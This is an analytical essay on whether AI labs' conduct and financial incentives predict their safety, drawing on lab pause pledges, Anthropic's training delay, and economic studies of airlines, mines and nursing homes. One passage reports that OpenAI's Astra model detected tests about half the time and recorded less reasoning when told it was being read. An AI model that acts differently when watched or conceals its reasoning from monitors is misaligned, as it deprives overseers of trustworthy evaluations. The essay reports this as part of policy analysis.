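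Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within two days. The heads of four leading American labs now publicly supported pacing, but their endorsements had the same weakness as the June promises. None of the labs had to slow down, because Trump rejected the idea and Chinese state media treated it as a plot to hold China back.

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A lab that raced anyway would face some embarrassment, which is unlikely to deter it when the potential reward is this large.

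The government has shown that it can hold back several labs at once. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But officials acted with few published rules, and they controlled who could use finished models, so a lab could keep building its next model while it waited for permission to sell the last one.

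### OpenAI's threshold proposal

On 22 November Pachocki made the more specific proposal that developers agree on limits no one would cross until people got better at understanding and monitoring AI. One such improvement would be a successor to the programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To get the log-perplexity, researchers take the probability it gave to the token that really came next, take minus the logarithm, and average over the whole text:

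log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the correct token)

A lower number means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures, which OpenAI measured on code it had kept out of training. The last column converts them into the typical probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

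| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The level at which a model began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects more transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

A number is appealing because labs could write it into an agreement. Favaro and Clark had said a pause needs a defined trigger, and such a number is a candidate.

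The proposal has serious problems, most of which Pachocki listed himself. Labs use different training data and different test sets, so their scores aren't comparable. A model can also become more capable by reasoning for longer, without any change in its perplexity. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which rivals presumably can't use. A lab that wanted to cheat could report a worse score than the true one. So the proposal helps labs define a slowdown but not verify that one is happening.

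Pachocki also named no initial limit or starting date, and no other developer had signed up, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A lab can also propose a limit for selfish reasons, because it gives followers time to catch up with the leader. OpenAI did make a small sacrifice without waiting for anyone to agree. It published its measurements, which Pachocki said would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stood.

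### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay that didn't depend on a rival. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's main reasons: to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would postpone training further if it needed to.

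Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The staff moves are probably the best evidence in the announcement, because good researchers are scarce and more than 100 people would know if the company had made the transfers up.

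Amodei calls Anthropic's 14-day rule an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

As a made-up example of how much such a rule would slow a lab, suppose each new model lets researchers work 25% faster than the previous one. During a 14-day wait with the old model, researchers would do what takes 11.2 days with the new one, so they would lose 2.8 days. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose 12 to 18 days. The loss grows with the improvement in each model, so the rule would slow a lab most when its AI was speeding up research most. That seems sensible, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety work,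 and that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check.

The same complaint applies to the delay, because outsiders never saw the original schedule. On LessWrong, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, expected a whistleblower to come forward if the delay were fake.

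In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about the delay and given the risk of someone stealing the weights as the reason, which helps a little. The company could easily remove much of the remaining doubt by letting evaluators with inside access examine the old schedule and publish what they find. METR's evaluators had that kind of access from 12 August to 29 October.

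The delay probably does little for the world by itself, because it holds up only one stage of the work at one lab while other labs can keep going. It can still be a useful signal, since an observer who wants to know how Anthropic behaves cares about what the company gave up.

### Whether an act can be costly if investors reward it

Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement. Reports differ on how much, mainly because they refer to different times of day. The prices come from MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* and *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.

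| 30 November 2026 | Share price | Change from previous close of $91.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | $96.62 | +5.2% |
| Earlier report | $98.85 | +7.6% |
| Later report | $106.45 | +15.9% |

About two thirds of the rise came after the market opened. Some of it probably came from index funds that had to buy the stock, since MSCI was adding Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Other AI stocks were recovering too, and an analyst had just published a high estimate of Anthropic's revenue. But joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

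A simpler reason not to read much into the price is that investors had been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for five weeks. Those who thought it would cost the company money could already have taken that into account when they bought the shares. Only new details, such as the exact length of the delay, the 14-day rule and the staff moves, could change the price on 30 November.

But if investors really did like the delay, a careless lab would want to announce one too, and the announcement would be weak evidence that a lab was careful. This idea can be tested, because SpaceX and Alphabet also have publicly traded shares. If delays reliably raise share prices, their labs should start announcing some. If the labs don't, their leaders presumably think a delay would do more harm than good.

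A decision can also hurt the people who make it even when shareholders gain. Anthropic's founders control most votes. They own a lot of stock, so a higher share price partly makes up for a smaller lead, but not fully, because they believe they need to stay at the frontier. The lead may also have shrunk by less than six weeks. Another LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, observed that OpenAI had slowed down by about the same amount that autumn because of its own safety problems.

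The delay is modest evidence that Anthropic is careful. It gave up something without waiting for its rivals, and the staff moves would be hard to fake. But the company chose a moment when its main competitor was also in trouble.

It also doesn't show that Anthropic would stop if things looked worse. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. If Amodei's answer is no, the game describes his position on slowing down but not on stopping, because he wouldn't prefer a joint stop even with perfect verification.

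### The race to the top

Amodei hopes more broadly for a race to the top, in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Governments can then require practices that already work. If this happened with enough practices, labs would benefit more from being cautious, and a law would be less necessary.

There is some evidence that labs copy each other. A year after Anthropic published the first safety framework, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had frameworks too, and 16 companies had said they would produce something similar, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Recruitment can't fully explain this, because outsiders who had helped develop the idea were privately urging companies to adopt it.

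Within days of Amodei offering to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic, Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But thezvi reports that both labs have since given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Bad practices may spread in the same way. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival was less careful, and OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. Both companies faced the same pressure, so OpenAI may have thought of it independently. It is equally uncertain whether labs copied the good practices from each other.

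The practices that spread most easily have been those that burden labs least. A framework takes only staff time, and evaluators are only a nuisance. When Anthropic announced its delay, no rival promised to match it, though OpenAI published a post the same day asking every frontier lab to promise never to build superintelligence if that meant losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

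The main objection to the race to the top is that a lab has to compete in the ordinary race to take part. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. METR found that AI capability on well-specified tasks at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. A rival that sees this has a strong reason to automate its own research.

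Anthropic didn't start the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was still holding Claude back, and Google hurried out Bard in response. Anthropic's effect on the pace is probably much larger now that it is one of the leaders.

RogerDearnaley's comment gives a way to compare the two effects. He imagines that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and about 60% if anyone else does. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of getting there first. The overall chance of a good outcome is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60%, or 68%, compared with 60% if Anthropic drops out. Its presence helps by 8 percentage points, or by 11 if its example also raises its rivals' chance from 60% to 65%. But if having one more strong competitor makes every lab hurry, and this lowers each lab's chance by more than 11 points, the world would be better off without Anthropic, even counting its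 good influence on rivals.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and each lab's leaders are likely to choose flattering ones. Altman can do the same calculation with OpenAI as the safer lab, and Hassabis can do it with Google DeepMind. If each leader believes their own lab is the careful one, they all have a reason to keep going and end up with 1 point each.

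## Financial pressure and safety in other industries

Six AI labs over a few years are too few cases to show how reliably financial incentives predict safety. Airlines, mines, factories and nursing homes include thousands of firms and have had many accidents. Economists have studied these industries to check whether firms under financial pressure, or with a particular kind of owner, do more harm.

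### Profits and airline accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) with its number of accidents the following year. An increase of one standard deviation in the margin (7.6 percentage points) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

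Differences in management between airlines probably don't explain the link between profits and safety. Good managers might be good at both, but the link became stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years.

The effect seemed strongest at small airlines. Rose found no clear effect among the six largest, and suggested that inspectors may watch these airlines more closely or that the airlines can raise money more easily. AI labs also raise money easily, but they have nothing like an aviation inspector.

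The study's main weakness is that airline accidents are rare. The average airline had a fatal accident about every six years, so Rose relied mostly on accidents in which nobody died. Even then, the basic estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Earlier researchers had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents, which Rose attributed to small samples.

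BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past, and accidents were most likely when profits were close to the company's target. If that is right, an airline in serious financial trouble can be safer than one about to hit its target.

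### Just meeting the forecast

The same pattern appears in workplace safety. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel studied US companies whose profits met or barely beat stock market analysts' forecasts. Such companies have often strained to meet those forecasts. The sample covered 868 firms and 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

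About one worker in 24 was injured each year at firms that just met or narrowly beat financial forecasts, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at the first group after the researchers controlled for other differences between firms. Injury rates were also higher where firms had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and where employees had produced more.

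The weakness is that Caskey and Ozel had to infer the pressure from a firm landing just above a forecast, which can also happen by luck. Nobody recorded a manager telling staff to skip a safety check.

The most useful finding for AI is that the link between financial pressure and poor safety was weaker in some firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) lists firms in highly unionised industries, firms in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and firms with many government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. In each case, someone made harm to workers expensive for the company.

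Attention from investors isn't always bad for safety. Analysts set targets that managers strain to meet, but they also ask managers questions. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms with more analysts following them had lower injury rates, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors.

### Debt, cash and booms

Safety measures cost money now, while their benefits come slowly and are hard to measure, so a company short of money may cut them first. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) tested this with injury records from 25,380 workplaces of 2,251 listed US companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries were 5.6% higher the next year. In a workforce with average injury risk, that is 4.4 injuries per 100 workers instead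 of 4.1.

Debt can't settle the question of cause, because a badly run firm may both borrow too much and hurt its workers. So Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed how much cash firms had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit dried up, which squeezed firms whose loans happened to be due.
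- During the 2000s swings in the oil price changed the cash available to oil producers, and the researchers looked at injuries in those companies' other businesses.

Injuries fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut injuries by 8% to 12%. None of the three tests is conclusive alone. Injury trends at the firms squeezed by the credit crisis already differed from those at other firms before it began, and the oil test involved only 19 companies. But a single hidden cause could explain the results only if it produced the same pattern in all three tests.

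Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw later replied that the sample was small and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. AI scorecards have the second problem, since a lab can meet every criterion and still neglect something the scorecard doesn't cover.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also links financial pressure to injuries. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain more say over how it spends money, and the paper reports that the resulting pressure to cut costs makes workplaces more dangerous.

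This evidence suggests that richer firms should be safer, but a boom both enriches a firm and raises the cost of stopping work. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated these two effects in US metal mines. When world prices rose, injuries and rule-breaking increased substantially, because time spent on safety meant giving up ore that was now worth more. When a price change gave a mine more cash without making its current output more valuable, injuries fell.

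Linch's argument for parent-owned labs considers only how much cash they have. Google can afford a delay more easily than Anthropic can, but because AI is booming, a month's delay now would lose Google more cloud sales and more ground to competitors than it would have in 2022. In the mines, the cost of stopping usually mattered more than the extra cash. If AI labs are similar, Google's wealth should help safety somewhat, but the boom could easily cancel the benefit.

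### Private equity in nursing homes and factories

A private equity firm typically uses a lot of borrowed money to buy a company, tries to make it more valuable and sells it within three to seven years. Few owners have stronger incentives to raise profits, so private equity is a good test of how such incentives affect safety.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 US nursing homes that private equity firms bought, using the records of 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays. About one patient in six died during the stay or in the 90 days after it. In a simple before-and-after comparison with other for-profit homes, deaths in that period rose by about 2% after a buyout.

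That comparison was misleading because the new owners' homes admitted healthier patients. The researchers corrected for this by using the distance between patients and homes. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, so some end up in a private equity home mainly because of where they live, which has little to do with how ill they are. Measured this way, going to such a home raised the risk of death by 11%, or roughly 18 more deaths per 1,000 average patients. Nursing assistants' hours per patient also fell by 3%, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled.

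The weak point is that private equity firms choose which homes to buy, and the method doesn't fully account for that, so a randomly chosen nursing home might fare differently after a buyout. Earlier, smaller studies found little change in quality after buyouts, though most didn't look at deaths.

The result was the opposite in factories, warehouses and shops. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) compared workplaces whose listed parent company went through a buyout with similar workplaces in the same industry. Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% over the four years after the buyout. Companies could have faked this drop by reporting fewer injuries, but surprise inspections also found fewer serious violations. The main doubt is again that buyers choose their targets, so the buyouts may not have caused the improvement. There was no clear change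 after buyouts of companies that were already private.

Cohn told Texas McCombs, in *Workplace Injuries Decline After Private Equity Buyouts*, that the researchers had expected injuries to rise under private equity, but injuries fell. The three specialists knew the owners' incentives well and still got the direction wrong, which is a reason to be cautious when someone confidently deduces a lab's behaviour from its ownership.

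The two results probably differ because of who pays for the harm. An injured factory worker costs the owner money in lost output, insurance and fines, so an owner who wants profit has a reason to prevent injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw put the cost at very roughly $99,000 per injury. A nursing home loses much less when it gives poor care, because patients struggle to judge quality and the government pays most of the bills.

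AI models can harm both a lab's customers and other people. If a model deletes a customer's files, the lab loses that customer, so a profit-seeking lab will want to fix the problem. If a model helps somebody start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the lab, and the damage could far exceed what the company is worth. Strong profit incentives should therefore do much more to prevent the first kind of harm than the second.

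### Rare disasters in coal mines

Most workplace injuries are sprains and cuts, which are less severe than the harm people fear from AI. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) is the study that comes closest to that kind of harm. It covers 4,257 American coal mines and follows individual mines as they pass between private owners and publicly traded companies. A mine's geology stays the same when its owner changes, so the comparison is fairer than one between different mines.

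When mines had listed owners, inspectors found nearly 57% more violations that could cause unlikely accidents, but no increase in violations that could cause the most likely ones. Deaths rose about fourfold relative to the average for the whole sample, and miners produced 13% more coal per hour. Managers of listed companies seem to have saved money on precautions they would probably never need.

All of the increase came in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry attribute this to scattered shareholders, who can't tell whether profits are down because of prices or bad management, so managers cut corners to protect their jobs. This result and Charles and colleagues' finding that high prices made metal mines less safe can both be true, because Gilje and Wittry measured only the difference that a stock market listing makes, not what happens at mines in general.

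Gilje and Wittry also looked at what happened when the government moved or closed inspection offices. Once inspectors were much further away, violations rose at mines with publicly listed owners and didn't change at privately owned ones.

The biggest weakness is that companies choose which mines to buy and when to list their shares. Also, only 68 owners were ever listed, and deaths are so rare that a few bad accidents can change the estimate substantially.

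The mechanism behind this result fits AI labs poorly, although the result sounds alarming now that Anthropic and SpaceX have recently listed their shares and OpenAI plans to. Ordinary shareholders can't easily sack Elon Musk, who holds most of SpaceX's votes, or Anthropic's leaders, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. An AI catastrophe could also kill the people who run the labs, whereas a distant mine owner is safe from a roof collapse. The finding about which precautions disappeared carries over better. If pressure makes a lab careless, the lab would probably neglect measures against unlikely disasters first, and it could keep a good record on everyday problems for years while doing so.

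### Pollution and the parent company

In *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, Shive and Forster (2019) compared US companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. Independent private firms were less likely to pollute, and to be penalized by the environmental regulator, than listed firms in the same industry and place. Firms with private equity backing did no better than listed ones. Because the study compared different companies, unmeasured differences between them may explain part of the gap.

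None of this tests whether a lab is safer inside a larger company. The nearest evidence is about who pays to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. In 1998 the US Supreme Court's *Bestfoods* ruling made parent companies harder to hold liable in regions where courts had held them liable more readily, and left the law much the same elsewhere. Akey and Appel used this difference between regions in *The Limits of Limited Liability* and found that subsidiaries whose parents gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution. These subsidiaries spent less on pollution control and didn't produce more.

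The effect came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries, which couldn't have paid for a clean-up themselves. The study covers one American law and one kind of harm, but its design is good because no company chose where the law would change.

One argument for labs like Google DeepMind is that a rich parent has more to lose, but this encourages care only if courts can reach the parent's money. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of companies between the top and bottom of a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, since firms may deliberately put their dirtiest plants in the lowest layers. Still, anyone who trusts a lab because of its parent should ask whether the parent would be liable.

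### How well a firm's own record predicts

Cohn and Wardlaw's data also allow a rough comparison of how well incentives (here, debt) and past injury rates predict injuries. They estimated that 65% of any difference between a firm's injury rate and the average carries over to the next year. A firm one standard deviation worse than average has about 55% more injuries, so it would be expected to have about 36% more than average the following year. One standard deviation more debt predicts only 5.6% more injuries.

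So a firm's injuries last year predict its injuries this year much better than its debts do. This is partly because some types of work are always more dangerous than others, as a sawmill is more dangerous than an office whatever its managers do. But injury rates varied more within industries than between them, so the type of work probably isn't the whole explanation.

This is good news for people who judge AI labs by their conduct, but only if they look at results, such as injury rates. Much of what the scorecards count is policies, reports and voluntary commitments, and a firm with a good safety policy can still have a very high injury rate.

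Even records of harm can mislead when companies report on themselves. Rose also studied airline incidents, meaning hazards that didn't end in an accident. Among the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Rose warned that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents, which would make them look worse than careless ones. Similarly, an AI lab that publishes every case of its models misbehaving could look worse than a less careful lab that doesn't.

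Requiring firms to disclose their safety records may make them safer. Gilje and Wittry cite research by Christensen and colleagues on a US law that made listed mining companies include their safety records in their financial reports. The companies' mines became safer and less productive afterwards.

### What carries over to AI labs

The first difficulty is that six labs are too few for a researcher to detect small differences in safety. Employers in the US private sector recorded 2.4 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so a researcher with data from a few thousand workplaces can detect a difference of 5% or 10% in injury rates.

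If each lab had one serious incident a year and high financial pressure raised that rate by 10%, three labs under low pressure would have about 15 incidents in five years, and three under high pressure would have 16.5. Chance alone would typically move the gap between the groups by five or six incidents. For the real difference to be twice as large as this chance variation, the low-pressure group would need about 840 incidents, which would take 280 years.

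It is also unclear whether small failures predict large ones. Rose thought it was reasonable to count both fatal and non-fatal airline accidents because they probably had the same causes. The evidence from coal mines suggests otherwise, since the extra violations involved unlikely accidents rather than the most likely ones. The worst harms from AI haven't happened, so nobody can check which pattern holds for AI.

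The other big difference is oversight. These studies measured the effects of financial pressure that remained despite inspectors, fines, insurers and unions. AI labs face much less oversight, so financial pressure could affect them more than it affects an airline. But the best-funded labs have enough cash to survive a delay, and some of their leaders worry more about catastrophe than the average factory owner worries about minor injuries. We can't tell from these studies which difference matters more.

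### How strong a starting estimate incentives justify

An observer might use a lab's incentives to estimate its chance of a serious safety lapse before looking at its conduct. The studies give a rough idea of how much incentives should affect that estimate. Suppose an average lab has a 30% chance of a serious lapse in some period (an invented figure). The table shows how the measured effects would change that figure if they carried over unchanged to AI labs.

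| Finding | Change in harm | 30% becomes | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more debt (Cohn and Wardlaw) | +5.6% | 32% | 1.1 |
| Just meeting profit forecasts (Caskey and Ozel) | about +12% | 34% | 1.2 |
| Private equity in nursing homes (Gupta and colleagues) | +11% | 33% | 1.2 |
| Buyouts of listed companies (Cohn and colleagues) | -11% to -15% | 26% to 27% | 0.8 |
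| Listed owners, violations risking unlikely accidents (Gilje and Wittry) | +57% | 47% | 2.1 |

Most of the effects in the table are small. In the earlier example of a careful and a careless lab, a single delayed model tripled the odds that the lab was careful, which would outweigh any of them. Financial pressure justifies modestly raising the odds of trouble, perhaps by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, and up to about 2 for precautions against rare disasters. The higher figures allow for weak oversight of AI and rest on judgement.

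The type of owner justifies an even smaller change to the estimate. Private equity made factories safer but increased deaths in nursing homes, and no study here compares standalone firms with similar firms owned by a rich parent company. Knowing only that a lab belongs to a large company should barely move the estimate in either direction. It is more useful to know whether the lab is chasing a target, what a delay would cost it, and who would pay for an accident.

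These figures apply to everyday choices about how much care to take. None of the studies looks at a firm deciding whether to stop its main work while its rivals carry on, as a pause commitment requires. The best evidence about that decision is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges, which supports a much stronger expectation than anything in the table.

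## Combining conduct and incentives in one assessment

An observer who starts with an estimate based on a lab's incentives has to decide how much the lab's conduct should change it. The labs' histories help make that decision only where conduct and incentives pointed to different outcomes.

| Case | What conduct predicted | What incentives predicted | What happened | Could the case tell them apart? |
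|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | The directors would prevail | Microsoft and the staff would prevail | Altman returned within a week | Yes, for incentives |
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | The safety team would get the computing power | Other work would take it | The team reportedly never got it | Yes, for incentives |
| OpenAI's dangerous models, 2026 | A full halt | No halt | Two short pauses and a cancelled release | Partly, since the truth lay between |
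| Anthropic's pause commitment | It would keep the promise | It would drop the promise once it became expensive | It dropped the promise | Yes, for incentives |
| The Pentagon's terms | Anthropic would refuse | Anthropic would sign | It refused | Yes, for conduct |
| Claude Mythos | A delay until safeguards were ready | An early sale | A delay of under four months | Partly, for conduct, since Anthropic had a lead |
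| Anthropic's six-week delay | No slowdown unless rivals joined | The same | A delay without rivals | No, both were wrong |
| Google's weapons pledge | Google would keep it | Google had no financial need to drop it | Google dropped it | No, both were wrong |
| Google DeepMind's releases | Much research, few promises | Patience and full reports | Much research, a late report, rapid releases | Yes, for conduct |
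| Meta's best models | Free release | Free release | Meta kept the best one closed | No, both were wrong |
| xAI under SpaceX | More poor safety work | More caution | A lower grade | Yes, for conduct, over only four months |
| DeepSeek before 2026 | Silence about safety | Patience and careful testing | No published framework | Yes, for conduct, though it may test in private |

In the three cases that clearly favour incentives, a standalone lab gave in to pressure. Three of the four cases that clearly favour conduct instead tested whether money from elsewhere would make a lab patient. So observers predicted fairly well when they expected pressure to make a lab less careful, but badly when they expected a rich owner to make it more careful.

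Many of these predictions were reconstructed after the fact. Linch's ownership argument and Stein-Perlman's doubts about the 20% pledge date from May 2024, but the expectation that Anthropic would sign the Pentagon's terms is easy to claim in hindsight. With only twelve cases from six labs, a score of four to three is also weak evidence.

### From a starting estimate to a probability

The calculation needs a hypothesis that events could prove wrong, and "this lab is responsible" is too vague for that. A better hypothesis is that the lab would hold back a model when its own safety process requires it, but even that needs some detail.

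An observer should decide before looking at a case whether to treat testers' doubts as a warning, and how long a delay has to last to count. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not reach a verdict on Astra's safety, but OpenAI still released it. An observer who treats those doubts as a warning will say that OpenAI failed to hold the model back, while one who looks only at the company's final decision will say that the process never required it to stop.

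In this calculation, incentives set the starting probability, before the observer considers anything the lab has done. They also affect how much the observer can learn from each act, because giving up revenue is stronger evidence when the lab needs the money.

Suppose lab A is a standalone lab that has to keep raising money, and lab B belongs to a rich company. An observer starts by giving A a 20% chance of holding back a model when its safety process calls for it, and B a 30% chance. The odds are then 0.25 (20 to 80) for A and 0.43 (30 to 70) for B. B's odds are about 1.7 times A's, near the top of the range that studies of other industries could justify.

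The observer next considers what the labs have done. All the figures here are invented.

| Act | Chance if the lab would hold back a model | Chance if it would not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either lab publishes a safety framework | 99% | 90% | 1.1 |
| A refuses a large contract on principle | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| A drops a safety promise | 32% | 80% | 0.4 |
| B publishes a safety report late | 35% | 50% | 0.7 |

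Multiplying the starting odds by the ratios gives the new odds:

Lab A: 0.25 × 1.1 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.33

Lab B: 0.43 × 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.33

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Here 0.33 / 1.33 is about 25%, so both labs end up with the same probability.

A's result is more sensitive to the chosen ratios than B's. It depends on two large ratios that pull in opposite directions, and a small change to either would shift it a lot. B's record contains so little evidence that its result is mostly the starting estimate. B would end at 22% if the late report had a ratio of 0.6, and at 27% if it had a ratio of 0.8.

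The result also depends on the starting gap. If the observer thought B's position improved the odds by a factor of only 1.2, A would start at 26% and end at 32%, well ahead of B. Anyone who publishes such an assessment should therefore show the starting estimates as well as the results.

### What the same act reveals about different labs

If lab B refused the same contract as A, the ratio should be lower. A careless lab with a rich parent company might refuse 20% of the time, since it would hardly miss the money and would enjoy the good publicity. If a careful lab in its position would refuse 30% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5. Bad conduct, however, should count more against B. A small lab might publish a report late because it was short of staff, but B could have hired more people.

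It is difficult to quantify how much a lab risks by refusing a demand. In *Monthly Roundup #39* (2026), written before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, thezvi thought losing the military contract would be a shame but ultimately fine, with OpenAI and Google ready to take it over. thezvi saw the supply chain label as a far bigger danger because it could cause expensive disruption at many large companies. So most of the evidence of Anthropic's commitment comes from its defiance of that threat.

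Anthropic also gained goodwill from the dispute. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* observed a few weeks later that the dispute had let Anthropic present itself as the more moral company, even though the military was using its technology in a war. This goodwill reduces the credit Anthropic gets for refusing only if its leaders expected it when they refused. If lab A's leaders expected similar goodwill, a careless lab in A's position might have refused 15% of the time instead of 10%. The ratio would then fall from 3 to 2, and A would end at 18%.

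Ratios can also shrink over time. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants its Index to counterbalance competitive incentives by putting pressure on companies' reputations. If this works, careless labs will start doing things that earn good grades, such as publishing frameworks. That may well make AI safer, but those acts will be weaker evidence of a lab's intentions. Rosenstock raises the same problem when she asks how knowing that a signal earns a reward can undermine its meaning.

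### When future stakes are much higher

A lab's record mostly consists of decisions that delayed it by a few weeks or lost it a small part of its revenue. The decision that worries people most is whether to withhold a dangerous model when doing so could make the lab lose its place at the frontier. A company that turned down a contract might still release such a model if the alternative was ruin.

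An observer can allow for this by taking the square root of each likelihood ratio. This moves every ratio closer to 1, so 3 becomes 1.7 and 0.4 becomes 0.63. Since A's ratios multiply to 1.32 and B's to 0.77, the new odds are:

Lab A: 0.25 × √1.32 = 0.29, or about 22%

Lab B: 0.43 × √0.77 = 0.38, or about 27%

A falls and B rises, because both move back towards their starting estimates. More generally, the observer can raise each ratio to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives conduct no weight, 1 gives it full weight, and a half gives the square root. The right power depends on how closely the coming decision resembles the past ones, and can't be derived from probability theory.

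One weakness of the method is that it discounts every act equally. If the promise A dropped was to pause training, the stakes were already very high when A dropped it, so there is little reason to discount that act. An observer who takes square roots for A's framework and its refused contract, but leaves the dropped promise at 0.4, gets only 15%. Taking the square root for every act is too generous to a lab that behaved well when little was at stake and badly when the stakes were high.

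### Acts that come from one decision

Suppose lab A also delays a model, publishes a long report on its dangers and lets a few partners use it to fix their security flaws. All three acts follow from one decision not to sell the model yet, and a lab that has made that decision will probably write the report and find the partners whether or not it is careful. The observer should therefore give the delay a ratio of 2 and the other two acts ratios of about 1, which raises the probability that A is careful from 25% to 40%. Giving all three acts a ratio of 2 would multiply the odds by eight and wrongly raise the probability to 73%.

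The correct ratio for a second act takes the first as given:

ratio for both acts = [P(first if H) / P(first if not H)] × [P(second if H and first) / P(second if not H and first)]

H is the hypothesis, and P means "the probability of". If the first act makes the second almost certain whether or not H is true, the last bracket is close to 1.

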